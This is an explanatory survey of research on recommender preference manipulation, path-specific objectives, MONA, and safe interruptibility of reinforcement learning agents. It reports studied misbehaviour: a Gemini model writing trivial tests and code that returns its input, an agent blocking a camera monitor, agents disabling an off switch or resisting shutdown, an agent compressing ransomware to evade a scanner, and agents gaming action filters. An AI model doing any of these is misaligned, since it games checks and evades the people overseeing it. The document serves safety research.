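
### Tests with simulated and real users

Kasirzadeh and Evans showed in simulation that a standard Q-learning recommender could learn to change users' content preferences. Carroll and colleagues (2022) then compared myopic and long-horizon training. Their simulated users began with similar preferences and drifted towards ones they expected the feed to satisfy. Users whose preferences fell in either of two regions of the possible range chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them.

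Both recommenders used the same policy-gradient method. The long-horizon one moved users' preferences far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic one was not rewarded for making users easier to satisfy later, but its choices still had a much weaker effect of the same kind.

The researchers scored users' chosen items in three ways: by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have had if the recommender had shown random items. They also trained versions with a penalised objective, which added the second and third scores to the first. The figures are total scores averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

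| Items scored by | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random items | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

Without the penalty, the longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users would have got almost nothing from the items they chose, judged by their original preferences. With the penalty, the long-horizon recommender's engagement fell by 30%, but it did better than the myopic one on both of the other measures because it could plan to keep users near their original preferences. This improvement is less impressive than it looks, since the penalised training directly targeted the measures used to judge it.

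A real company can't observe preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from past choices. The model ranked the penalised and unpenalised long-horizon recommenders correctly but overestimated the unpenalised one, scoring it +1.28 by initial preferences and +2.05 by preferences under random items, when the true scores were −0.08 and −1.09. A company that used the model to decide whether a recommender was acceptable, rather than only to compare recommenders, could approve a harmful one.

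These experiments show that long-horizon training can exploit changing preferences, but not how often it does so. The researchers chose the set-up so that the incentive would affect behaviour, and real people may change in other ways.

Most studies of real users have not tested how optimising further ahead affects their preferences. The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues compared an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, without varying how far ahead the algorithm optimised. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks can show. Pinterest's live tests used an algorithm rewarded for users' later behaviour, but the results cover engagement and retention, not tastes.

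*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a temporary campaign to promote social good made a platform more engaging, even after the campaign ended. The evidence suggests that the recommender learned from what people did during the campaign and changed their feeds. A change in behaviour can therefore outlast the campaign that caused it because the recommender adapts to it, even if people's preferences stay the same.

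There is weaker evidence of something like lock-in. In *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, Rystrøm (2023) analysed Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018 and found that, by one measure, it had become harder for users to change their preferences. The analysis covered only users who had managed to change, and a trend in ratings can't establish that the recommender caused it.

### Path-specific objectives

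A designer may want a system to plan far ahead without rewarding it for changing people. One option is to replace long-horizon reward with a supervisor's approval, which later sections discuss. Another is to keep the long horizon and leave out any reward gained through a chosen variable. Farquhar and colleagues call this a *path-specific objective*. The agent that wouldn't push someone into a river to reach its ice cream used a simple version of this objective.

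The designer first divides the state of the world into a *delicate* part, Z, which the system should not use as a means to an end, and a *robust* part, which it may. A state is delicate if it is hard to specify a good reward for it and deliberate manipulation could easily do harm. The designer also chooses a default action, $\bar a$. Training then scores an action a by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,U_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}\,\big]$$

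This is the expected return if the system takes action a and then follows policy π, while the delicate part develops as it would have after the default action. It includes reward that the action produces through the robust part, but not reward from the action's effect on Z.

Suppose Bob's cognitive state is delicate and the default is to do nothing. If he starts in his natural state, the system calculates rewards as if he will stay there, so every conspiracy scores −100 and a longer horizon never makes influence worthwhile. But if a friend has already turned him into a conspiracy theorist, the system calculates rewards from that state, so showing a conspiracy scores +100 and doing nothing scores −100. The system therefore shows him one at every step. This keeps him influenced indefinitely, even though the objective doesn't reward this influence and inaction would have returned him to his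 natural state.

The method requires designers to know or decide several things. They need a causal graph that separates a person's preferences from other things that affect the score, and they have to be able to observe or estimate those preferences. They also need to predict how the preferences would have developed by default. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to do this:

- Simulate what would happen under a trusted default policy. This is the most principled option, but it requires a good simulator of the whole system.
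- Use a rule for how the delicate state usually changes, whatever the system does.
- Hold the delicate state at its present or initial value, which is reasonable if it would have changed little anyway.

Experiments on users can't supply most of this information. The objective depends on how a reader would behave next month if this month's articles had affected everything they usually do except the reader's opinions. No experiment can produce that reader, so designers need a simulator or further assumptions for anything beyond a single step.

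In Farquhar and colleagues' test on the simulated news recommender, all three methods reduced the drift in readers' interests by similar amounts, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% extra training time. The methods changed only the score that population-based training used to compare recommenders. The simulator supplied both the readers' interests and the rules for how those interests changed, but a real company would have to estimate them.

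Deciding what counts as delicate is a moral choice. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that designers need to know people's meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences. Diana might want an app to change her attitude to exercise but not her politics. A path-specific objective that treated all her attitudes as delicate would not reward a fitness app for helping her come to enjoy exercise.

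The method also depends on the delicate state being stable under behaviour that isn't aimed at changing it. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, the articles a reader finds most interesting also happen to be radicalising. A recommender that gets no credit for radicalising the reader will still show those articles because they are interesting. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes limiting the change itself, by capping how far a system may shift someone's preferences both in total and in a single step. Such caps would restrict side effects as well as rewarded influence. They still require an estimate of how the person would have changed otherwise, and a cap tight enough to protect the reader from radicalising articles could also stop the trainer from helping Diana.

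## Combining short-horizon training with far-sighted approval

Training on a one-step horizon gives a system no credit for slowly changing people, but it also gives none for useful long-term work. *Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval*, or MONA, keeps the one-step horizon and has a supervisor give higher scores to actions they expect to be useful later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose it in *MONA* as a way to stop training from producing harmful long-term strategies, even when people can't recognise those strategies as harmful.

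### Moving foresight into the score

At step t, ordinary reinforcement learning favours actions with a high expected value of the left-hand sum, while MONA uses the right-hand one:

$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad r^I_t + r^A_t$$

Here $r^I_t$ is the instant reward and $r^A_t$ is the approval, the supervisor's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. In practice one score can cover both.

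In the earlier example, the choice is between an article with a 50% chance of a click on both days and one that changes people's tastes, with a 40% chance today and 70% tomorrow. Ordinary training with γ near 1 favours the second. Under MONA, an editor scores each article without seeing tomorrow's clicks, and training favours the second only if the editor gives it over 0.1 more approval than the first. Training therefore favours the first article if the editor sees no reason to prefer the second, even if the editor doesn't notice that the second changes people's tastes.

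Farquhar and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring. Suppose an agent trained to earn money starts sending ransomware and is penalised when a scanner detects outgoing malicious code. Ordinary training can then reward the agent for compressing the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, the agent gets no extra reward for this unless the supervisor thinks compressing the code is a good idea.

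Approval can come from human ratings, a model of those ratings, a hand-written rule or an AI judge. It can also come from a slow and expensive process, such as a research project on an action's likely effects. But it must not depend on what happened after the action. If the editor waited for tomorrow's clicks and approved whatever had raised them, the score would again reward changing the reader's tastes.

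In a companion essay, also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah contrast two sources of foresight. MONA allows foresight via reward, which comes from a person's prediction that an action will be useful. It rules out foresight via optimisation, in which an algorithm credits early actions with later rewards whether or not anyone understands the connection.

### Which variables each agent has an incentive to control

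The paper's main theorem applies the path test for control incentives. In its diagram, action $a_i$ influences the state $s_i$, which determines the rewards for that step and affects the next state, $s_{i+1}$.

- An ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end of the episode, because a path $a_i \to s_i \to \dots \to s_j \to r_j$ reaches each later reward.
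- A MONA agent has a control incentive only on $s_i$, $r^I_i$ and $r^A_i$. Its action still affects later states, but no path leads from those states to the current score.

The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up situations where the supervisor will be easier to fool later. It still has an incentive to mislead the supervisor now, for example by making a bad action look promising. Decoupling, which collects feedback on actions other than the one carried out, targets part of this problem.

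The theorem is about the objective, so it doesn't guarantee that every algorithm with a one-step horizon will follow that objective. Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning sometimes failed to do so even at γ = 0. For neural networks, Farquhar and colleagues use policy gradients and split each episode into one-step episodes before updating, which is close to the method that passed Krueger's test. A developer who trained several models this way and kept the one with the best final results would be adding an outer loop that the theorem doesn't cover.

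### Reward hacking in one step or several

*Reward hacking* means getting a high reward in a way the designer would not want if they understood it. In single-step reward hacking, a policy gets a high reward for one undesired action, such as a chatbot agreeing with a user's false belief to get a good rating. In multi-step reward hacking, a policy follows an undesired strategy over several steps, at least two of which are needed together to get the high return. A step ends when the environment gives a response or reward that the policy could react to.

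MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks but not for single-step ones. Farquhar and colleagues consider this progress because they think single steps are easier to judge. A single step offers fewer ways to undermine the evaluation, and the developer can keep steps small enough to limit the damage. Over many steps, early actions can interfere with the evaluation of later ones or lead to situations unlike any that people have seen. This practical argument fails if a step is too large to evaluate.

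### A model that writes its own tests

The most detailed experiment uses Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, on short Python problems. Each episode has two steps:

1. The model reads a problem and writes ten tests, each giving an input and the correct output. A frozen copy of Gemini 1.5 Flash scores the tests from 0 to 1 for validity and correctness. It ignores coverage, so ten copies of one correct test can get full marks.
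2. The model sees its tests and writes code. The reward is the fraction of its own tests that the code passes, minus 0.002 for each character of code.

This represents work that people can assess only with the system's help. The researchers measured the code's real quality with their own tests for each problem, which they never used for training. They trained on 649 problems and held back 500. Gemini was already good at such problems, so they told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

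Ordinary training and MONA gave the same rewards at each step, but only ordinary training also credited the test-writing with the reward for the code that followed. Over ten runs of each method with different random seeds, ordinary training reached a higher observed reward than MONA but did worse on the held-out tests.

After 300 to 400 training steps, both models were writing better code, but the ordinary one was already choosing narrower tests. When asked to capitalise the first and last letters of every word in a string, it tested only single words and empty strings. The MONA model also tested whole sentences, single letters and a string containing only a space. After about 500 steps, the ordinary model was often repeating one trivial test ten times. When asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and wrote code that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA model called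 Python's sorting function. Returning the input saves eight characters, worth 0.016 points, and passes every test as long as the test list is already sorted. Later in training, the ordinary model usually returned a constant.

Models under both methods tried the hack during training, so MONA's success wasn't just due to the model never encountering it. Neither method rewarded coverage when scoring test-writing. MONA removed the pressure to make tests trivial but added none to make them thorough, so any coverage its tests had probably came from how Gemini already wrote tests.

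A second experiment with language models, on loan applications, gave a similar result. Ordinary training produced decisions based on information the model was supposed to leave out, and MONA did not.

### Blocking the camera

Camera Dropbox is a small grid world that allows longer strategies. An agent earns 1 point for each of two boxes it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 points per step. The designers want only one box in the hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box entering the hole, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push both boxes in.

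To simulate a supervisor with good foresight, the researchers computed the best policy for the intended task and used its expected future return as the approval. Blocking the camera loses a little reward immediately and doesn't help with delivering one box, so this approval gives the policy no incentive to do it. They then varied the optimisation horizon, from a single step up to the full 50, and reduced the quality of the approval by adding random noise.

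With perfect approval and a horizon of one, the agent delivered one box as intended. Longer horizons made it more likely to block the camera. With noisy approval, the agent often failed to deliver any box when its horizon was very short, and it needed a longer horizon to perform well. Even with a lot of noise, it did the job without hacking at an intermediate horizon. With no approval, the agent also needed a longer horizon to complete the task, but it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

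In another version, the agent needed up to three boxes to block the camera. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before hacking appeared. A real developer wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes, so they couldn't use this result to choose a safe horizon. A longer horizon can also reduce reward. In a small example from the paper, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

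The researchers also started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. With MONA, the policy unlearned this hack in about as many steps as it took to learn the intended behaviour from scratch. This is good evidence that MONA changes what training rewards as well as which strategies the agent explores.

### When approval depends on outcomes

Farquhar and colleagues found that hacking returned in the loan experiment when they automated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task after each action and using the result as the score. The model in training couldn't coordinate with its own future self, but the frozen model reacted to whatever the first step gave it. The horizon was still one step, but approval now depended on the outcome, so training rewarded first steps that steered the frozen model towards a high-scoring result.

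They describe a range of ways to produce approval, listed here roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | What training can reward |
|---|---|
| The supervisor predicts whether the action would help if the supervisor finished the task | Steps in plans the supervisor could carry out |
| The supervisor predicts how useful the action is if the agent continues | Steps whose value the supervisor can see |
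| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, estimates its value | Also hacks that the predictor foresees and the supervisor doesn't recognise |
| The supervisor finishes the task in a simulator | Also nudging the supervisor into completing a hack |
| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator |
| The supervisor waits for the real outcome and assigns credit as ordinary training would | Everything ordinary training rewards |

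The prediction market is the least obvious problem. Traders who realise an action will lead to high reward will bid up its value, even if the reward comes from a hack. The supervisor then approves of the hack without understanding it. The main experiments used the second kind of approval.

One reply in the discussion below the companion essay recommends letting the supervisor of a computer-using agent see the immediate result of each action. This would prevent simple mistakes, such as approving a click on the wrong link, without making the score depend on the task's final outcome.

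Suppose the approval is the exact future return that an expert's policy π would earn after the action. The instant reward plus the approval is then the expert's Q-value, $Q_\pi(s,a)$. Choosing the action with the highest $Q_\pi$ in every state is one round of policy iteration, and Farquhar and colleagues prove that the resulting policy earns at least as much as the expert. MONA can therefore do better than imitation. But updating approval from results requires care. If the supervisor keeps measuring the improved policy's returns and using them as the new approval, the repeated rounds amount to long-horizon training, as with the recommender retrained on session watch time.

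### Learning the approval from data

The Camera Dropbox experiments computed approval from a known good policy, which a developer wouldn't normally have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) replaced this approval with a learned approximation. One classifier predicted the probability of the intended behaviour from the time, state and action, and another predicted the probability of hacking. The approval was the difference between the two probabilities.

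| | Ordinary training | MONA, exact approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Behaved as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Training steps | about 1,000,000 | about 1,000,000 | 1,536 |

The first two columns are weaker confirmation than they seem, because Heath took them from the original researchers' released result files and did not repeat the training. The third column comes from a new run, but it was about 1/650 as long as the originals, and most of Heath's settings had only one run each. An agent that rarely completes the task has little opportunity to hack. Heath says that longer training might improve the agent's performance or bring the hacking back, and that the classifiers may have been too weak to teach it any coherent behaviour.

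The learned approval also relied on examples that distinguished hacking from intended behaviour. MONA is meant for supervisors who can't recognise hacks, and they wouldn't have such examples.

### What MONA gives up

MONA will usually earn less observed reward than ordinary training because it doesn't maximise total reward. Where the reward is a good measure of success, MONA therefore performs worse. It excludes strategies that people don't understand, whether they are harmful or excellent. For example, in 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players but turned out to be brilliant. A human supervisor would probably have disapproved of the move, so MONA would have struggled to teach it.

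Performance also depends on the supervisor's foresight. If the approval were the exact future return of the best policy, MONA would find that policy. If the supervisor has poor foresight, MONA may learn little, or the developer may have to lengthen the horizon and accept more risk of reward hacking.

MONA does not prevent hacks that a model can complete in a single step. In the programming experiment, some models wrote code that recognised each test input and returned the expected answer. The penalty for long code, not MONA, made this a poor strategy. MONA's protection also depends on the size of a step. If the model wrote its tests and code in a single step, MONA would not prevent it from writing trivial tests with trivial code.

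Removing the incentive for a behaviour doesn't guarantee that the behaviour won't occur. The actions that look best to the supervisor at each step could happen to lead to a harmful result. A model whose goals differ from its reward could also reason its way to an action that commits its later selves to a plan. Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems because they thought developers could usually detect and fix reward hacking in them. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare disguised failures and don't trust the monitor to catch them.

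### Ngo's objections

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training makes supervision much harder without clear safety benefits. People only had to specify who won to train AlphaGo, but training it on approval would have required them to know the value of each move, which Ngo thought would have delayed it by years or decades. Rohin Shah, later the senior author of the MONA paper, agreed that this was a handicap. But he pointed out that nobody can wait a century to score an action with consequences that far away, so someone has to predict them, and it may be safer if someone other than the agent does.

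Ngo also argued that far-sighted approval can produce the same long-term planning as ordinary training. For any approval function M, there is a reward function that makes M the optimal Q-function:

$$R(s,a,s') = M(s,a) - \gamma \max_{a'} M(s',a')$$

For example, if an action has an approval of 5, the best approval available in the next state is 4 and γ = 0.9, the reward is 5 − (0.9 × 4) = 1.4. An agent maximising its long-term return values the action at 1.4 + 3.6 = 5, which equals the action's approval. If the approval favours actions that lead to distant goals, a capable policy may have to plan for those goals in order to choose well. Shah accepted that short-horizon training need not produce a system that thinks only about the short term.

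This equivalence is compatible with the MONA experiments. The reward R subtracts the best approval available in the next state, which cancels any gain from reaching a state where the supervisor is easily impressed. Ordinary training on the approval scores lacks this subtraction, so it can produce a different policy from the same feedback, as it did when Gemini wrote its own tests. The equivalence also assumes that the agent can't influence the training process. Ngo acknowledged that the two methods can differ sharply when the agent does have such influence, but doubted that this mattered much for tampering with code, since an agent is unlikely to discover such tampering by chance.

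Manipulating people is more likely during training, and here Ngo thought a competent myopic agent would be just as dangerous. Suppose an agent writes, one paragraph at a time, a novel that would end up containing persuasive propaganda. To judge the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction could persuade the supervisor. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thought it would be too vague for supervising complex work. For example, the supervisor of a rocket project must know which bolts the rocket will need months later.

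Shah's main defence was that small errors in approval are less dangerous than small errors in reward. In one well-known case, an agent playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points, instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of the circling. Ngo replied that a supervisor watching that closely could also have corrected an ordinary reward. He expected supervisors of complex tasks to judge actions mainly by predicting their outcomes, in which case approval would have many of the same problems as reward. Shah thought that people often judge actions in other ways, and that a supervisor with AI assistance could remain more capable than the agent being trained.

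### Two meanings of "myopic"

Shah and Ngo disagreed partly about the meaning of "myopic". Shah suggested that a supervisor could watch a whole episode and then score each action separately, and considered this myopic because the algorithm would not pass later rewards back to earlier actions. Ngo objected that a supervisor who had been manipulated into overrating the result would look back and approve of every action that led to it. The supervisor would then be assigning credit much as an algorithm that passed rewards back would, with the same effect. Ngo called this "semi-myopia".

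Training is myopic in one sense if an action's score ignores its actual effects, and in another if the supervisor, rather than the algorithm, decides which earlier actions deserve credit for later results. MONA needs both properties. When Gemini wrote its own tests, the score for the tests didn't depend on the code that followed, but ordinary training passed credit back from the code and produced the hack. With the frozen model, the algorithm passed no credit back, but the approval depended on the outcome and the hack returned.

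A discount factor of zero provides only the second property. *Open Problems with Myopia* calls agents with this discount factor "time-limited myopic" and treats them as one of several kinds of myopic agent. Its main example is an agent that imitates a person. Such an agent would never give the person a simple plan just to make their later behaviour easier to imitate. Ngo accepted that the argument about the novel may not apply to imitation, because the score depends on how closely the agent matches the supervisor and nobody has to predict where its actions lead, but doubted that systems trained this way could compete with those trained by other methods.

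## How Q-learning, Sarsa and evolution strategies respond to intervention

MONA changes the reward and how far ahead training credits an action. Two algorithms with the same reward and horizon can still differ in whether they teach a policy to influence a supervisor's interventions, because their updates are based on different assumptions about what the policy will do next.

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that earns 1 for carrying in a box from outside and 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors. On half of its trips outside it rains, and an operator shuts the robot down and carries it inside, which earns it nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 0.5 on average, so a robot that learns from those averages stays indoors, although the designers wanted it to fetch boxes and gave it a correct reward function. If the robot could disable its off button,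 learning from averages would push it to do that too.

### Interruption as a change of action

Orseau and Armstrong's remedy begins by treating an interruption as a temporary change to the agent's policy and not as an event in its environment. During an interruption the agent follows a fixed policy, such as stepping back from a cliff, and it then resumes its own. In state s it takes action a with probability

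$$\theta\, I(s)\,\pi^{INT}(a\mid s) + \big(1-\theta\, I(s)\big)\,\pi(a\mid s)$$

Here I(s) is how strongly an interruption is called for in state s, from 0 to 1, and θ scales the chance that the interruption takes effect. A learner is *safely interruptible* if its own policy still approaches the one that would be best if it were never interrupted again. The proofs require θ to start below 1 and rise slowly, because an agent that is always stopped at the same spot never learns what lies beyond it.

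Q-learning is safely interruptible, but Sarsa is not. Sarsa (state, action, reward, state, action) resembles Q-learning but updates its estimates using the next action taken instead of the best one. Orseau and Armstrong prove the difference with a two-state example. In the first state, action b gives a reward of 0.9 and leaves the agent where it is. Action a gives 1 and leads to the second state, where a gives 1 again but an interruption forces the agent to take b for no reward. With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, always taking a is worth 2 without interruptions and always taking b is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect on at least half of the visits to the second state, always trying to take a is worth less than 1.75. Q-learning still learns to take a, but Sarsa learns to take b and stay in the first state, where there are no interruptions.

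Some writers had argued that a superintelligent agent would resist shutdown because shutdown lowers its expected reward. Orseau and Armstrong describe a counterexample, an idealised agent that is impossible to build. It learns to behave optimally in any deterministic computable environment and is still safely interruptible, though in a weaker sense that averages over time.

### The term that decides

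Langlois and Everitt extend this from interruptions to any process that changes an agent's actions. Their *modified-action Markov decision process* adds one function to the standard model, $P_A(a\mid\pi,s)$, the probability that action a happens in state s when the agent's policy is π. The function can depend on the whole policy, so it covers a supervisor who inspects the network before letting it proceed, as well as broken motors and errors from compressing a model.

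The value-learning algorithms they compare share one update:

$$Q(S_t,A_t) \leftarrow Q(S_t,A_t) + \eta\,\big[R_t + \gamma N - Q(S_t,A_t)\big]$$

$A_t$ is the action that was actually carried out, and N is the estimated value of what comes next. Q-learning and Sarsa differ only in N. Instead of using this update, evolution strategies try many variations of a policy, add up the reward each one earns, and move the policy towards the variations that earned most.

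| Algorithm | Term for what comes next | Do interventions affect what it learns? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | $\max_a Q(S_{t+1},a)$ | No |
| Virtual Sarsa | $Q(S_{t+1},A')$, with $A'$ sampled from π | No |
| Empirical Sarsa | $Q(S_{t+1},A_{t+1})$, with $A_{t+1}$ the action carried out | Yes, through later steps |
| Evolution strategies | None; they use the total reward $\sum_t \gamma^t R_t$ | Yes, through every step |

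When a supervisor replaces the agent's move, the algorithm uses the resulting reward and next state to update the estimate for the replacement move, which did produce them. The estimate for the agent's own move doesn't change, so the intervention can affect the agent's preferences only through N. Q-learning fills in N with the best next action, whether or not the supervisor would allow it. Virtual Sarsa, which Orseau and Armstrong had proposed as "Safe Sarsa", samples an action from the agent's own policy. As exploration fades, that becomes the action with the highest estimate, so both algorithms arrive at the policy that would be optimal without a supervisor. Empirical Sarsa fills in N with the supervisor's replacement, so states where interventions reduce the agent's return get lower values, and the agent learns to avoid them.

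Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa converge in this way if the agent keeps trying every action in every state. This condition is stronger than usual here because a supervisor may block actions the agent needs to try. Empirical Sarsa converges only if its objective has a solution, which it may not. In their counterexample, a supervisor replaces action 3 only when the policy chooses it with probability 1. At any lower probability, action 3 has the highest value, above 2. At probability 1, its value falls to −0.8, below action 1's value of 2.

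### Two ways to get around a supervisor

An algorithm can only learn to get around interventions if the policy it produces depends on how the supervisor intervenes. Everitt, Carey and colleagues call this kind of dependence a *response incentive*. Langlois and Everitt divide it according to where the policy could counter the intervention:

- With an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours steering into states where interventions constrain the agent less, for instance by hiding from the supervisor or disabling an off switch beforehand.
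- With an *adversarial policy incentive*, training favours avoiding the intervention in the present step. The policy might choose an action that just misses triggering a constraint, or the network might take on a structure that looks harmless to an inspector.

In a causal diagram, a response incentive requires two paths from the intervention rule to the same reward, one through the choice of policy and one that bypasses it. The diagram allows an adversarial policy incentive if the paths meet before the policy has affected any state, and an adversarial state incentive if they meet at a state or later.

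Q-learning and virtual Sarsa admit neither incentive, because they optimise as though every chosen action were carried out. Empirical Sarsa admits only the state incentive, because it allows for interventions at later steps but picks its current action as if that action were sure to be carried out. Evolution strategies admit both, because they favour whatever raises the total reward. In a test where a supervisor vetted policies by simulating them, only evolution strategies learned to behave well in the simulation while exploiting a flaw in the reward outside it.

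Langlois and Everitt also mention an earlier experiment by Saunders and colleagues, in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the learned filter on its actions.

### The off switch and the whisky

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes two small grid worlds that show ignoring interventions is not always desirable. In both, the agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching a goal and loses 1 per step.

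In Off-Switch, the direct route to the goal passes through a cell where the agent has a 50% chance of being held until the episode ends. Pressing a button off this route disables the interruption. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports a return of 42 for an uninterrupted direct route and 38 for the detour to the button. An agent held in the cell loses a point per step for the whole 100-step episode, so without discounting the direct route averages (42 − 100)/2 = −29, much less than the detour's 38. An algorithm that takes interruptions into account learns to press the button, while one that ignores them learns to take the direct route because 42 is more than 38.

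In Whisky-Gold, a flask of whisky on the direct path to the gold gives the agent 5 extra points. After drinking it, the agent moves at random 90% of the time and takes much longer to reach the gold, so the designers want it to walk around the flask. But an algorithm that assumes its chosen moves will be carried out values the position after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. It therefore counts the 5 extra points but not the delay.

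Langlois and Everitt trained all four algorithms on both tasks. For the whisky task, they used a smaller grid and biased the random moves away from the gold.

| Algorithm | Disables the off switch | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No |

Each algorithm's final policies agreed across runs, although virtual Sarsa sometimes switched strategies during Off-Switch training, probably because of its fixed learning rate.

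No algorithm got both tasks right, because the model represents both a supervisor's stop and the effect of the whisky as a difference between the chosen action and the executed one. An algorithm that ignores such differences leaves the switch alone but also fails to account for how the whisky will impair it.

A designer can avoid this by deciding, for each kind of intervention, which action to record. If the training data for Whisky-Gold contain the move the agent chose, not the random move that replaced it, Q-learning treats drunkenness as part of the environment. It then learns that moving towards the gold often fails after drinking, and avoids the flask. This works only if the intervention depends solely on the policy's choice in the current state, so it can't handle a supervisor who simulates the policy in other states.

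The same choice of which action to update can undo the protection in Off-Switch. Leike and colleagues had to change their code so that when the mechanism replaced a move left with a move up, their Q-learning agent updated its estimate for "up". If it had updated "left" instead, the agent would have learned that moving left often fails in that cell, and the button would have become worth pressing. The protection also depends on the interruption replacing the agent's action. If a supervisor instead cuts the power or deducts points, Q-learning takes the loss into account like any other consequence.

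Ignoring interventions has a drawback even when they come from the supervisor. Orseau and Armstrong consider an agent that its operators switch off every night at 2 a.m. The agent shouldn't resist the shutdown, but it should put its work in order beforehand, and an agent that expects never to be interrupted has no reason to do that.

### Why "on-policy" and "off-policy" don't predict the result

Leike and colleagues trained two neural-network agents for a million steps each. Rainbow, an off-policy form of Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, while A2C, an on-policy policy-gradient method, learned to use the button. This fits their explanation that off-policy algorithms ignore interventions and on-policy ones respond to them.

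Whether an algorithm is on-policy does not determine which incentives it admits. Virtual Sarsa is on-policy, because it evaluates the policy it is currently following, but it ends up with the same policy as Q-learning, which is off-policy. Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies are also on-policy, but they admit different incentives.

The standard version of Rainbow adds up the actual rewards from several steps before using the estimated maximum. Leike and colleagues reduced this to one step because, with three, the agent quickly learned to avoid the whisky. The extra steps put the results of executed actions into the update, even though most people would still call the algorithm Q-learning. A three-step version could therefore also learn to press the button.

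Ignoring a supervisor's overrides also does not protect against other pressures. Q-learning sometimes cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma test with γ = 0, and decoupled approval stopped it from tampering only after a correction.

### Policy gradients and language models

Developers usually train language models with policy gradients, which Langlois and Everitt's theorems don't cover. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether such methods could easily be made safely interruptible. Policy gradients credit an action with a return that includes the effects of any later intervention. This suggests that they, like empirical Sarsa, create an adversarial state incentive, and A2C's use of the button fits that prediction.

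Langlois and Everitt tested REINFORCE on a one-step choice between rewards of 1, 0 and −1, with a mechanism that favoured whichever actions the policy made least likely. Evolution strategies exploited this by mostly choosing the worst action, and earned 0.55 on average. The three value-learning algorithms always chose the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE split its choices almost evenly between the best and the middle action and earned −0.54, so it neither ignored the mechanism nor exploited it. This is probably because its update formula is derived for actions the policy itself picks, so the update no longer follows the slope of the expected reward when the mechanism intervenes. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account to later work.

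Recent robotics research treats adaptation to interventions as useful. *FAITH* (2026) trains humanoid robots with a safety filter that can replace their actions. It uses proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. The update credits the proposed action with the return earned after filtering, which lets the policy adapt to the filter. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a policy trained behind a filter may come to rely on it. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) explains one reason. When a filter maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, they all earn the same return, so training does not favour the less unsafe proposals.

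Penalising the policy for each correction, a common fix, puts the intervention into the reward, so even Q-learning will respond to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it when it descended too fast near the ground. A lander trained only to avoid these stops kept away from the ground and never landed.

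Leaving overridden steps out of the policy update only partly removes the effect of overrides on what a policy learns. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) uses this method when training drones with PPO, so that a proposed turn gets no credit for what a supervisor's turn achieved. But the network that estimates future returns still learns from the interrupted flights, and earlier actions still get credit for what happened during the override. Because the researchers scheduled overrides at random, the drones had little opportunity to learn to avoid them. The study was about how well drones fly after getting control back. Giving the policy information about overrides helped, and the best design cut collisions after an override by 74%.

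Orseau and Armstrong point out that discarding interrupted episodes may also bias learning. If a supervisor steps in mainly when a route is going badly, the remaining episodes make that route look better than it is.

There is no direct evidence for language models, because no study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained the same model with different update rules while a supervisor overrode its actions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, come closest. They tested four existing models on text versions of the Off-Switch and Whisky-Gold grid worlds but did not train them on either. All four scored near the maximum on Whisky-Gold. One Qwen model also did very well on the safety measure for Off-Switch, but only because it wrongly treated the interruption cell as an item to collect and walked into it. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded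 tasks and analyses the reasons agents give for not complying, such as finishing the task first. Neither study can show which update rule produced the behaviour, because both tested models that were already trained.

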